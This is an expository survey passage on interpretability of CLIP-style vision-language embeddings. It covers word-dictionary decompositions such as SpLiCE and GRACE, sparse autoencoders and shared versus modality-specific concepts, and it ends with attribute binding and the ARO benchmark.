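TextSpan describes a head across many images, while Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) describe one image at a time in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. Their vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. They first filtered out explicit material and near-duplicates. CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into an atom of the dictionary.

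Because of the modality gap, image embeddings lie away from the word embeddings. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from the image's embedding and the average vocabulary embedding from each word's embedding, then rescales every vector to length 1. To see what this removes from the image, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image embedding and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which relate to photographs in general.

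With *z* as the centred image embedding and the centred atoms as the columns of *C*, SpLiCE looks for the weights *w* that solve

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j$$

The first term is the squared distance between the weighted sum of words and the image. The second is a penalty proportional to the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Weights cannot be negative, because a negative amount of a word rarely means anything. Even antonyms do not have opposite embeddings in CLIP. Before centring, the average cosine is 0.72 between a word and its antonym, and 0.87 between a word and the same word with "not" in front.

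λ acts as a threshold. If the dictionary held only one word, with cosine *c* to the image, that word's best weight would be *c* − λ, or zero if *c* is below λ. With λ at 0.25, a cosine of 0.35 would give a weight of 0.10. Bhalla and colleagues mostly used λ between 0.2 and 0.3, which left 5 to 20 words per image.

When there are several words, each one gets weight only for the part of the image embedding that the others leave unexplained. Suppose two words have cosines of 0.35 and 0.34 with the image and 0.9 with each other. The first word gets a weight of 0.10 and the second gets zero. If a slightly different image swaps the two cosines, the weights swap too. The penalty keeps near-synonyms off the list, but a tiny difference in cosine can determine which word stays on it.

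Bhalla and colleagues give the result for a photo whose human caption is "A knife stabbing an orange with a sad face." The steps are:

1. The image encoder, an open version of CLIP called ViT-B/32, turns the photo into 512 numbers.
2. SpLiCE subtracts the average embedding of MS COCO photos and rescales the result to length 1.
3. A solver finds the 15,000 weights that minimise the expression above, nearly all of them zero.
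4. Sorting the remaining weights gives the description.

| Word or phrase | What it seems to describe | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| vitamin c | The fruit | 0.10 |
| oranges | The fruit | 0.08 |
| fresh orange | The fruit | 0.06 |
| depression | The sad face | 0.04 |
| unhappy | The sad face | 0.04 |
| food background | The setting | 0.03 |
| macro shot | The close-up view | 0.03 |

These top seven entries don't include the knife or connect the sadness to the orange. The weights are small because the penalty shrinks them, so only their relative sizes are meaningful. SpLiCE turns the list back into an embedding by adding the weighted atoms to the average image embedding and rescaling the result to length 1.

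### What the word list keeps and loses

Embeddings rebuilt from a short list of words would classify images as well as the originals if the list captured everything CLIP uses. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy without task-specific training stayed at 96% on STL10 (ten classes of everyday objects), but fell from 67% to 66% on SUN397 (scenes), from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007.

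The loss can be much larger when the classes are more specific. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 61.9% to 42.9% on ImageNet with another version of CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues note that many ImageNet classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, which are hard to describe in one or two common words. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably.

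SpLiCE also assumes that the embedding of a picture of two things is roughly the sum of the embeddings of each. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two ImageNet images in opposite corners of a blank picture. The best combination of the two separate embeddings used nearly equal weights, 0.48 and 0.45, and had a cosine of 0.76 with the embedding of the combined picture. Two random images in this model have an average cosine of about 0.3, so combining the embeddings of two images unrelated to the picture would give a cosine of about 0.37. The embeddings are therefore partly additive, but about 42% of the squared length of the combined picture's embedding remains unexplained, even with only two images in the picture.

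The word lists can still carry information that people can check. For the class "woman" in CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, "bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten most common concepts. When the researchers looked through the 600 images, they found at least 70 that showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. For photos of cars from 1991 to 2012, the weight on "yellow" roughly followed the share of yellow cars each year.

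Editing the list of words has fairly specific effects on the rebuilt embedding. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photos of faces, accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. They also removed words such as "forest" and "bamboo" from Waterbirds images, which raised a classifier's accuracy on waterbirds against land backgrounds from 48% to 60%. These edits show that a word's weight carries the matching information. Unlike removing attention heads, they change the embedding after CLIP has computed it, so they don't show that the image encoder computes anything like a sum of words.

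### Preserving similarities instead of the embedding

SpLiCE solves a separate optimization problem for each image and is designed to reproduce the image's embedding exactly. Peirone and colleagues argue that a sum of text embeddings cannot fully reproduce an image embedding because the two modalities have different geometries. Their method, GRACE, instead learns one mapping for all images and is meant to preserve the similarities between them.

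GRACE starts from what Peirone and colleagues call visual evidence, which is the cosine between the image and each word. A small trained network multiplies each cosine by a number between 0 and 1, so that it can turn down redundant words. A softmax converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and the weighted sum of word embeddings goes through a trained rotation *Q*:

$$\tilde z_i=Q\sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j$$

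Here *c<sub>j</sub>* is the embedding of word *j* and *w<sub>ij</sub>* its weight for image *i*. The main part of the training objective compares the rebuilt embeddings with the originals across a batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec}=-\sum_i\log\frac{\exp(\tilde z_i\cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\tilde z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}+\sum_{i,k}(\tilde z_i\cdot\tilde z_k-z_i\cdot z_k)^2$$

The first term is a contrastive loss like CLIP's, except that it matches each rebuilt embedding to its original. The second pushes the cosine between each pair of rebuilt embeddings toward the cosine between the original pair. The third favours weights concentrated on few words, and the fourth favours similar weights for images of the same category. The fourth term uses category labels, which on ImageNet are the image classes.

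The rotation helps match the rebuilt embeddings to the originals but doesn't affect the pairwise term, since rotating all the vectors together leaves the angles between them unchanged. Preserving similarities alone cannot ensure that the weight on "dog" has anything to do with dogs. That connection comes from the cosines at the start. Peirone and colleagues tested how much freedom the mapping should have and found that a freer mapping reproduced the original model's behaviour better, but its word weights matched human judgement less well. When they compared video descriptions with human judgements of similarity, the correlation was 0.54 with no rotation, 0.51 with a rotation and 0.48 with an unrestricted matrix. Agreement with the original model's choices in a video-retrieval test was 67%, 78% and 80% respectively.

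On images, Peirone and colleagues compared GRACE with SpLiCE and with EXPLAIN-R, an earlier method that takes its words from a separate captioning model.

| Embeddings | ImageNet accuracy | Same ImageNet prediction as CLIP | Right MS COCO caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.9% | – | 51.9% |
| SpLiCE | 42.9% | 51.3% | 32.3% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8% | 50.2% | 44.2% |
| GRACE | 48.0% | 60.2% | 41.8% |

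GRACE's predictions are the closest to CLIP's, but about four in ten still differ. Part of its advantage over SpLiCE on ImageNet comes from training on that dataset with class labels. On Flowers102, which was not used in training, GRACE scored 32.1% and CLIP scored 63.4%. On Food101, GRACE scored 62.7% and CLIP scored 80.9%.

For video, GRACE was trained on 3.8 million clips of everyday activities and tested on 610 pairs of videos that people had rated for similarity. Comparing the word weights of the two videos gave an average correlation of 0.56 with the human ratings, compared with 0.51 for SpLiCE's weights. The original model scored 0.52 by a different procedure, which compared each video with the other's caption. GRACE's rebuilt embeddings scored 0.42 by that procedure. The weights therefore work well for comparing two videos, but the rebuilt embeddings are worse than the originals for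 matching videos with text.

GRACE's descriptions are also less compact than a list of ten words. With a vocabulary of 2,139 words, the 50 largest weights accounted for 73% of the total weight. Spreading the weight over many words makes GRACE less sensitive to errors in any one of them. When Peirone and colleagues deleted a prominent concept in example pairs, GRACE's similarity score barely changed, whereas SpLiCE's dropped. But if deleting a word has little effect, that word explains less of the score.

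### Reading a prompt after training

The same decomposition works on text embeddings. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, applied it to *prompt learning*, which tunes the text given to CLIP for a particular task. They studied CoOp, which can start from a prompt such as "A photo of a" followed by a class name. CoOp adjusts the embeddings of the opening words by training on labelled images, while both of CLIP's encoders stay fixed. This improves classification, but the learned prompt no longer corresponds to any sentence.

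PromptSpLiCE decomposes each class's text embedding before and after training into weights on the same 10,000 words from LAION captions. In tests on 11 datasets with 16 training images per class, an average of only 1.6 of the ten words with the largest weights before training were still in the top ten afterwards. Another 6.8 fell below rank 100, and 6.8 words rose from below rank 100 into the top ten.

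The turnover was greatest on EuroSAT's satellite images, where on average 0.3 of the ten words stayed in the top ten and accuracy rose by 60.3 points. For the class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, and "defend" and "baseman" entered it. Turnover was lowest for breeds of cats and dogs, where an average of 3.1 words stayed. For the car class "2012 FIAT 500 Convertible", "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top while "typewriter" moved up. Across the 11 datasets, larger changes in the word weights tended to go with larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.64), though EuroSAT may account for much of this.

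CoOp's training objective depends only on how similar each image is to the different class prompts. Nothing in it rewards a prompt for resembling language. Kamiya and colleagues illustrate this by calculating how the loss would respond to a small increase in one word's weight. Apart from factors that scale the whole response, the effect depends on

$$f\cdot c_j-(f\cdot z)(z\cdot c_j)$$

where *f* is the image embedding, *z* the prompt's embedding and *c<sub>j</sub>* the word's direction. The expression is zero for a word that points exactly along the prompt, because adding more of it would not turn the prompt. It is large for a word that has something in common with the image that the prompt lacks. Such a word need not describe the class in a way people would recognise. An unreadable prompt can therefore work well, and its top words are a poor guide to what it does. "Baseman" on the list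 for cropland is not evidence that CLIP associates crops with baseball.

Part of the turnover may be unrelated to individual classes. CoOp can share its trained vectors among all the classes of a dataset, so training may move every class embedding in a similar direction. Such a shift barely affects which class ranks first, for the same reason that a constant offset between images and texts does not, but it could put the same odd words on every list. "Baseman" also moved up for a class in a dataset of textures, which fits this explanation. Subtracting the average trained prompt before the decomposition would test it.

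The figure of 1.6 also includes an unknown amount of noise from the decomposition. Kamiya and colleagues warn that closely related words can replace one another in the solution, as in the two-word example above. They used a low penalty of 0.01, which left about 450 words per prompt, so the top ten are a small part of each description. They did not decompose slightly reworded versions of the original prompt, which would show how many words change without any training. Swaps between synonyms are a less likely explanation for the clearly unrelated words that appeared, so the change in the prompts is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

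### Whether a good fit says anything about the words

The main objection to all these methods is that a fixed vocabulary limits the description to the words it contains, and a large vocabulary can fit almost any vector.

In a space of 512 dimensions, the closest of 15,000 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.17 with it. By a rough calculation, a well-chosen sum of 20 of these directions reaches about 0.6, even though none of them means anything. A close reconstruction is therefore evidence for the words only if it is closer than random directions could achieve.

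Bhalla and colleagues ran this comparison for SpLiCE, using 15,000 random vectors. The word dictionary was often no better than the random one on cosine similarity to the original embedding, but it was much better at classification and retrieval. They conclude that the words capture an image's meaning but not the other information in its embedding. This is plausible, but words have an advantage in classification without training, because a sum of text embeddings starts out closer to class-name embeddings than a sum of random vectors does. The tests on glasses and yellow cars are better evidence, because they check specific words against facts about the pictures.

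SpLiCE matched CLIP's accuracy when it could use 512 words per image. That result is not evidence that the words describe the image well, since 512 suitable directions can rebuild any vector of 512 numbers. The same concern applies to PromptSpLiCE, which reached a cosine similarity of 0.98 with about 450 words. Kamiya and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors, which might do nearly as well with that many terms.

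Peirone and colleagues tested GRACE with several vocabularies but do not report results for a random one. Replacing words from ImageNet captions with words from LAION lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 48.0% to 47.4%, but Flowers102 accuracy fell from 32.1% to 25.1%. For video, a list of 414 concepts written by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well at retrieval as the full vocabulary of 2,139. The researchers present the similar results from quite different lists as robustness, but these results also mean that retrieval accuracy can hardly confirm that any particular word is right. The similarity ratings depended more on the vocabulary, with the correlation falling from 0.56 to 0.42 when the researchers cut the list to 79 words.

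A different kind of error occurs when the vocabulary lacks the right word and the method picks the nearest ones instead. GRACE's strongest concepts for ImageNet's oscilloscopes included "ultrasound", "heartbeat" and "casio g". Peirone and colleagues present lists like this as a way to find biases in the model, but a vocabulary without "oscilloscope" could produce the same list. EuroSAT's high turnover may likewise reflect a shortage of words for satellite images, as Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge. TextSpan's pool has a related problem, because after a first round Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more phrases of the kinds they had noticed, such as colours and letters. This made heads more likely to receive those labels.

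Some newer methods find the directions first and look for words afterwards. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) extract visual concepts from the image encoder and have multimodal language models label and filter them. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) learn a rotation of CLIP's space in which a few coordinates describe each image, then name each coordinate after the nearest word in a vocabulary. With their method, a word missing from the vocabulary can still lead to a wrong label, but it no longer changes the decomposition.

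## Learned concepts and whether images and text share them

Learning the dictionary from the embeddings instead of a word list allows a more direct test of whether images and text share concepts. If the same atom is active for photos of surfboards and for captions that mention them, the two modalities share that concept. If photos activate one atom and captions another, either the model represents the concept separately for each modality or the method has split a shared concept. Two studies of largely the same models disagree about which of these happens.

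### How a sparse autoencoder learns its atoms

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two layers. The encoder turns an embedding *x* into a list of activations *z*, one for each atom, and the decoder adds up the atoms in those amounts to rebuild the embedding:

$$z=\Pi(Wx+b),\qquad \hat x=z_1d_1+z_2d_2+\dots+z_Kd_K$$

Training adjusts the weights *W*, the constants *b* and the atoms *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d<sub>K</sub>* to minimize the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction. The function Π sets most activations to zero. In a TopK SAE, it keeps only the *k* largest. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so the SAE can use more atoms for a crowded photo than for a plain one.

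The dictionary has several times more atoms than the embedding has dimensions, for example 4,096 atoms for CLIP's 512 dimensions. If all the atoms could be active at once, the SAE could reconstruct an embedding in infinitely many ways. Because only a few can be, training favours atoms that each represent something many inputs share.

Unlike SpLiCE, an SAE computes its activations in one step, and its atoms start without names. Researchers name an atom by looking at the images and captions that activate it most.

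### Most atoms are active on one modality

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on four models (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2), using 600,000 embeddings of MS COCO photos and captions for each. They compared five dictionary-learning methods and chose BatchTopK, which reconstructed the embeddings slightly better than the others for a given number of active atoms.

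They first checked whether retraining gives the same atoms. They trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings from different random weights. For each pair of runs, they matched the atoms one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, then averaged the similarities. The average was only 0.16 over all 4,096 atoms. But 512 atoms accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and these averaged 0.92. The other 3,584 must average about 0.05 or less, so they hardly recur from one run to the next.

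The most used atoms stand for common things such as "red" or "two women". Many rare atoms also have a clear meaning, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, but they contribute so little to the reconstruction that each run finds different ones. Changing the training data from five images per text to five texts per image altered how many atoms each modality got, but the most used atoms stayed much the same. Claims about rare atoms therefore need checking across several runs, unlike claims about heavily used ones, which already have decent support.

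To find out which atoms the modalities share, Papadimitriou and colleagues computed a modality score for each:

$$\text{modality score}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_i]}$$

The score is 1 for an atom that only images activate, 0 for one that only texts activate, and 0.5 for one equally active on both. In all four models, most scores lay near 0 or 1. When the researchers weighted each atom by how much it was used, atoms that respond to only one modality accounted for almost all of the activation.

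### Why one concept can end up in two atoms

A unimodal atom, one active only on images or only on texts, does not necessarily encode modality itself. Papadimitriou and colleagues projected every embedding onto each atom and tested whether the projections separated images from texts. Many of the most used atoms separated them almost perfectly, but a substantial number of unimodal atoms did hardly better than chance.

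The cut-off in Π causes this mismatch. Suppose a "surfboard" atom scores 0.31 on a surfing photo and 0.26 on its caption, and an atom needs 0.28 to be among the largest. The atom then gets a positive activation for the photo and zero for the caption, though the scores differ by only 0.05. Across thousands of inputs, most unrelated to surfing, the atom's image and text scores overlap almost completely, so its direction is a poor classifier of modality. But if captions always score slightly lower, the atom is active only on images, and the SAE needs another atom for surfboards in text.

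Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for such counterparts with a *bridge score*, which they compute for every pair of atoms over matching images and captions:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\cdot(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

The score is high if atom *i* tends to be active on the image when atom *j* is active on the caption, and the two also point in similar directions. It linked an image atom for surfboards to a cluster of text atoms for related descriptions, and a text atom for bananas to image atoms for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up. The researchers concluded that the space is organised mainly by modality, and that pairs of unimodal atoms connect related meanings across modalities. The score's first factor is an average product rather than a correlation, so two atoms that are active on nearly every input can score high without sharing any particular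 meaning.

The split may also reflect a real difference in the embeddings. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then matched atoms whose activations rose and fell together across image-text pairs. In CLIP, the image and text atoms for "baseball" had an activation correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.58, and the cosine for "policeman" was 0.50. Even the best-correlated atoms also pointed in clearly different directions in three other dual encoders.

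Because of this difference, a shared atom can't represent both directions exactly. If one atom has to represent two equally important directions with a cosine of 0.58, the best choice is the direction halfway between them, which leaves 21% of the squared length of each unexplained. Lee and colleagues prove that an SAE with enough atoms, trained only to reconstruct its inputs, does best by giving each direction its own atom. They recommend training a separate SAE for each modality and matching their atoms afterwards. Some of the difference may come from the SAEs, since retraining on identical data also changes the atoms' directions. Judging by the average cosine of 0.92 between runs, that effect seems much too small to account for the difference in heavily used atoms.

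### A penalty that favours shared atoms

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, read the split differently. They argue that, of the many dictionaries that fit the embeddings, ordinary training happens to pick one that hides the shared concepts. To choose a better one, they assume that a concept both modalities really share has the same average energy in each, where energy is the squared activation:

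$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\big[z_k^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\big[z_k^2\big]$$

This is called the Iso-Energy Assumption, and it applies only to shared concepts. Captions never mention bad cropping, for example, so an atom for it doesn't have to satisfy the assumption.

Their loss adds a term to the usual reconstruction error. For a batch of *n* matching pairs it is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\beta\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(z_i^{\text{image}},z_i^{\text{text}}\big)$$

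The added term is the average cosine similarity between the activations for an image and those for its caption. An atom that is active for only one of them adds nothing to this similarity, so training with this term favors atoms that are active for both. The term's weight β is small, around 0.0001, to keep the reconstruction accurate.

The loss is stricter than the Iso-Energy assumption. An atom that responded to dogs in pictures and to cars in captions could satisfy Iso-Energy by having equal energy in both modalities. But it would hardly raise the cosine, because a dog photo and its caption would not activate it together.

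The base network is a matching-pursuit SAE. It finds the atom closest to the embedding, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced this design and found that, without any penalty, it gave more bimodal atoms than standard SAEs in four models. A picture of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah" may activate different atoms in the first steps, which deal with modality, and then activate the same "zebra" atom.

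Dhimoïla and colleagues first tested the penalty on artificial embeddings whose true atoms they knew. In one dataset, each shared concept had nearly the same direction in both modalities. In the other, each concept's direction differed between modalities, which violates the assumption. In the table, atom distance is the average distance the learned atoms would have to move to match the true ones. Activation match is the average cosine between the learned and true activation patterns.

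| Artificial data | Measure | Plain SAE | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds | Atom distance | 0.396 | 0.184 |
| Assumption holds | Activation match | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Assumption violated | Atom distance | 0.197 | 0.185 |
| Assumption violated | Activation match | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The penalty helped a great deal where shared atoms existed and changed little where they did not, so at this strength it did not create false ones. But an activation match of 0.52 is far from full recovery. The SAEs were also set to the true dictionary size and the true number of active atoms, which are unknown for a real model.

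### Results on six models

Dhimoïla and colleagues trained SAEs on a million image-text pairs from LAION, both with and without the penalty. They used embeddings from two sizes of CLIP, two of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Each SAE had eight times as many atoms as the embedding has dimensions, and 20 were active per input. They count an atom as bimodal if images account for between 5% and 95% of its energy. This range is wide enough to include an atom with 19 times as much energy in one modality as in the other. However, they report that most atoms lie near 0, 50 or 100%, so the exact limits matter less.

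Their alignment ratio divides the sum of bridge scores for all pairs that include a bimodal atom by the sum for pairs of two unimodal atoms. A ratio above 1 means that bimodal atoms account for most of the match between images and captions. The last two columns of the table give recall for the penalised SAEs before and after the researchers deleted the unimodal atoms. Recall here is how often the right partner ranks first among 256 candidates.

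| Model | Alignment ratio, plain SAE | Alignment ratio with penalty | Recall on LAION | Recall on MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 0.33 | 4.23 | 88.2% → 76.0% | 53.4% → 43.0% |
| CLIP, large | 1.57 | 4.09 | 90.9% → 89.1% | 56.6% → 53.6% |
| OpenCLIP, small | 4.07 | 16.02 | 95.2% → 93.3% | 61.7% → 57.5% |
| OpenCLIP, large | 8.74 | 16.58 | 96.4% → 96.4% | 67.8% → 63.3% |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 90.7% → 90.1% | 63.6% → 58.1% |
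| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 30.7% → 31.3% | 63.6% → 60.0% |

The ratio rises about thirteenfold in the small CLIP and by a factor of 1.6 to 4 in the other five models, so Dhimoïla and colleagues' statement that it rises by more than an order of magnitude across models holds only for the small CLIP. Pairs with a bimodal atom hold about 94% of the total bridge score when the ratio is 16.58, but about 60% in SigLIP 2, where the ratio is 1.48. The other 40% in SigLIP 2 comes from pairs of unimodal atoms, the kind that Papadimitriou and colleagues described, so Dhimoïla and colleagues' claim that bimodal atoms carry the entire alignment signal is too strong for that model.

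The penalty reduces reconstruction accuracy only slightly. The share of variance that the SAE explains fell from 85.9% to 83.7% for the small CLIP, and by 1.2 percentage points or less for the other models. The penalty is weak enough that the SAE can still use separate atoms for images and text where sharing them would make reconstruction much worse. This could explain why the loss is small even if image and text directions differ as much as Lee and colleagues found.

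### What the unimodal atoms contain

In the penalised SAEs, most atoms are bimodal and moderately used, while a few unimodal ones have very high energy. The most used text atoms are near-copies of one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. No two of them were ever active together, and collectively they were active on 46% of all inputs. Half the inputs are texts, so nearly every caption activates exactly one of these atoms. Together they act as a constant that the SAE adds to these captions, and this constant is the offset between the modalities.

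This probably also explains part of the earlier result. In the formula of Papadimitriou and colleagues, embeddings consist only of atoms, so some atoms have to supply the offset. Those atoms would have large activations on almost every input of one modality, and would make up much of the total activation even in a model with many shared concepts.

The less-used unimodal atoms hold more specific information. Some image atoms respond to logos, covers or badly cropped pictures, and some text atoms respond to news, traditional holidays or strings of famous names.

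To remove the modality gap, Dhimoïla and colleagues set all unimodal activations to zero and rebuilt the embeddings from the bimodal atoms. On LAION, this reduced the distance between the small CLIP's image and text means from 0.72 to 0.04. Subtracting each modality's mean also closes that distance, but the image and text embeddings are still distributed differently. The researchers tested this by classifying embeddings as captions or images using a threshold on the distance to the tenth-nearest image. Accuracy was 100% on the original embeddings, 99% after they subtracted the means, and 63% after they removed the unimodal atoms (chance is 50%).

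Deleting the unimodal atoms lowered the small CLIP's recall on LAION by 12 points, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the deletion collapses the gap "without harming performance". The other five models lost at most 2 points on LAION but 3 to 5.5 on MS COCO, which the SAEs had not seen in training. Subtracting the means preserved recall better, with changes between −1.1 and +1.9 points on MS COCO. The unimodal atoms therefore contain some information that helps match images with captions.

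These comparisons also start from a low baseline, because all the figures describe embeddings that an SAE has rebuilt from 20 atoms. Reconstruction alone lowered recall on MS COCO by 13 to 18 points. On ImageNet, it lowered the small CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 35%, and deleting the unimodal atoms then lowered it by only one more point. Dhimoïla and colleagues list this dependence on reconstructions as a limitation. The bimodal atoms may carry most of what the SAE captured, but the SAE failed to capture much of what the model uses.

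### From a ruby to a sapphire

If images and text share atoms, a sentence should be able to edit a picture's embedding. Dhimoïla and colleagues illustrate this with a photo of a ruby and the text "is not red but blue". The aim is an embedding that matches a photo of a sapphire:

1. Embed the photo and the text with the model's two encoders.
2. Pass both through the SAE to get their activations.
3. Set the text's unimodal activations to zero and rebuild it from the bimodal atoms.
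4. Add the result to the rebuilt photo embedding.
5. Search for the images closest to the sum.

The usual method skips the third step and adds the whole text embedding, including the part that marks it as text. As a result, the sum falls in a region that contains no embeddings of real images.

They measured the effect on FashionIQ, a dataset of clothing photos in which each example has a starting image, a target image and a sentence describing the difference. A threshold on the distance to the tenth-nearest target image distinguished the ordinary sums from real image embeddings with 86 to 99% accuracy. When the sums used only the bimodal part of the text embedding, accuracy fell to between 61 and 76% in five models. For the small CLIP, the paper reports 77% in one place and 63% in another. The edited embeddings are much closer to those of real images, but still partly distinguishable from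 them.

Search results on FashionIQ hardly changed, with the average of top-10 and top-50 recall rising by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points from baselines of 68 to 82%. A large gain would have been surprising, since all the candidates are images and a nearly constant offset barely affects their order. The cleaner edit should matter more when another system has to use the resulting embedding as if it came from a real picture, for example to generate an image, but FashionIQ does not test that.

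### Whether the penalty finds shared concepts or produces them

The rise in the alignment ratio is weak evidence that the penalty finds atoms that describe the model better, because a penalty of this kind would probably raise the ratio either way. The added loss term grows when an image and its caption activate the same atom. The products of those paired activations also enter the ratio's numerator, multiplied by the atom's cosine with itself, which is 1.

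Recall after deleting unimodal atoms is a fairer test, because the penalty does not train it directly. In all six models, the penalised SAE lost less recall than the plain one. For the small CLIP, recall fell by 12.5 points with the penalty and 22.4 without it. Even in this test, though, the deletion removes less from a dictionary that puts less into its unimodal atoms.

Dhimoïla and colleagues respond to the objection that their penalty favours shared concepts by pointing to the artificial data, where it left the result almost unchanged when there was nothing to share. This response holds for a weak penalty. In their sweep on CLIP, a β below 0.0001 had almost no effect, and a β above 0.001 always produced SAE atoms that were active on every input. Such atoms have equal energy in both modalities but carry no information about either. The useful range therefore spans about a factor of ten,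 and they choose the largest β that lowers the explained variance by less than 0.05. They saw no such atoms at that setting, but they list the sensitivity to β as a limitation and call for a more principled way to set it.

The paper's appendix has stronger evidence that shared atoms exist, because it comes from SAEs trained without the penalty. On the small CLIP, a plain TopK SAE had an alignment ratio of 1.98, against 0.33 for the baseline, a plain matching-pursuit SAE of the same size. With eight times as many atoms and 50 active at once, an unpenalised BatchTopK SAE reached 2.71 and the penalised one 2.69. These results count against the claim that the structure is "invisible to classical SAEs", but they support the view that the model has shared directions.

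In the same comparison, dictionaries from different training runs were further apart with the Iso-Energy penalty than without it. The average distance between them rose from 0.15 to 0.22 in the smaller size and from 0.26 to 0.32 in the larger. The penalty was meant to narrow the choice among dictionaries that fit equally well, so retraining should have given more similar atoms. This casts doubt on how far the penalty can identify the right dictionary.

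Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, also attribute part of the split to the training objective. They prove that if matching embeddings have positive cosine similarity and a fully split dictionary can reconstruct them, another dictionary exists in which every matching pair shares active atoms. This dictionary needs only one more active atom per input, but it also adds one atom for each pair in the dataset, so the theorem does not show that a small set of shared concepts would be enough.

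In practice, Kaushik and colleagues encourage sharing with a different penalty, which adds up the following over all atoms:

$$\sum_k\sqrt{\big(z_k^{\text{image}}\big)^2+\big(z_k^{\text{text}}\big)^2}$$

If an image and its caption both activate one atom with strength 1, the penalty is √2 (about 1.41). If they activate two separate atoms with that strength, it is 2. The SAE also gives each modality its own constant, so the atoms don't have to represent the offset between modalities, and it hides some activations at random during training. In CLIP and in a model of sound and text, it produced more atoms that respond to both modalities, and fewer that never respond, than standard SAEs did.

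CLIP-type models very likely contain directions shared by images and text, since several kinds of SAE find them, including some that aren't trained to favor them. The number of shared directions, and how much they contribute to the match between images and captions, depend too much on the SAE's type, size and penalty to be treated as properties of the model.

An atom can also be active on both modalities without meaning the same thing in each. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, tested this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an adapter-based model, using one dictionary for image patches and text tokens. Language models summarised what activated each atom in images and in captions, then judged whether the two summaries agreed. At the fifth layer, 77% of the atoms with a clear summary were active on both modalities, but the summaries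 agreed for only 29% of those. One atom, from a later version of the dictionary, responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. These rates are rough because the judge saw only ten examples per modality.

Liao and colleagues call that later version a structured SAE. They divide each image into 20 regions, using the model's attention and the distance between patches, and add two penalties. One discourages an atom from being active in several regions, and the other encourages the patches in a region to use the same few atoms. Neither penalty applies to text, yet agreement between the image and text summaries rose at all four layers they examined, including from 29% to 34% at layer 5 and from 33% to 37% at layer 10. Cleaner visual atoms apparently make the shared atoms easier to interpret in text too.

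But fewer atoms were active on both images and text, with the share at layer 10 falling from 77% to 48%. The proportion of atoms that were active on both and agreed in meaning, which is the product of the two rates, fell from 25% to 18% at that layer. It also fell at layers 15 and 20, and rose only at layer 5, from 23% to 24%.

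## Whether the shared space records which word belongs to which object

A robot told to "pick up the red cube beside the blue sphere" has to identify which object is red, not just detect red, blue, a cube and a sphere. Researchers call this link between a property and its object *attribute binding*. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" use the same words but describe different scenes. A *bag-of-words* model treats each caption or image as an unordered collection of concepts, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

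Describing an embedding as a sum of word directions, as SpLiCE does, has the same limitation. The directions for "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" add up to the same vector whichever colour belongs to the cube. If CLIP's embeddings were only such sums, an image would match "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" equally well.

### A caption and its swapped version

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark called ARO to test this. Part of it uses photos from Visual Genome, a dataset which labels the objects in each photo and their attributes. The model has to choose between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

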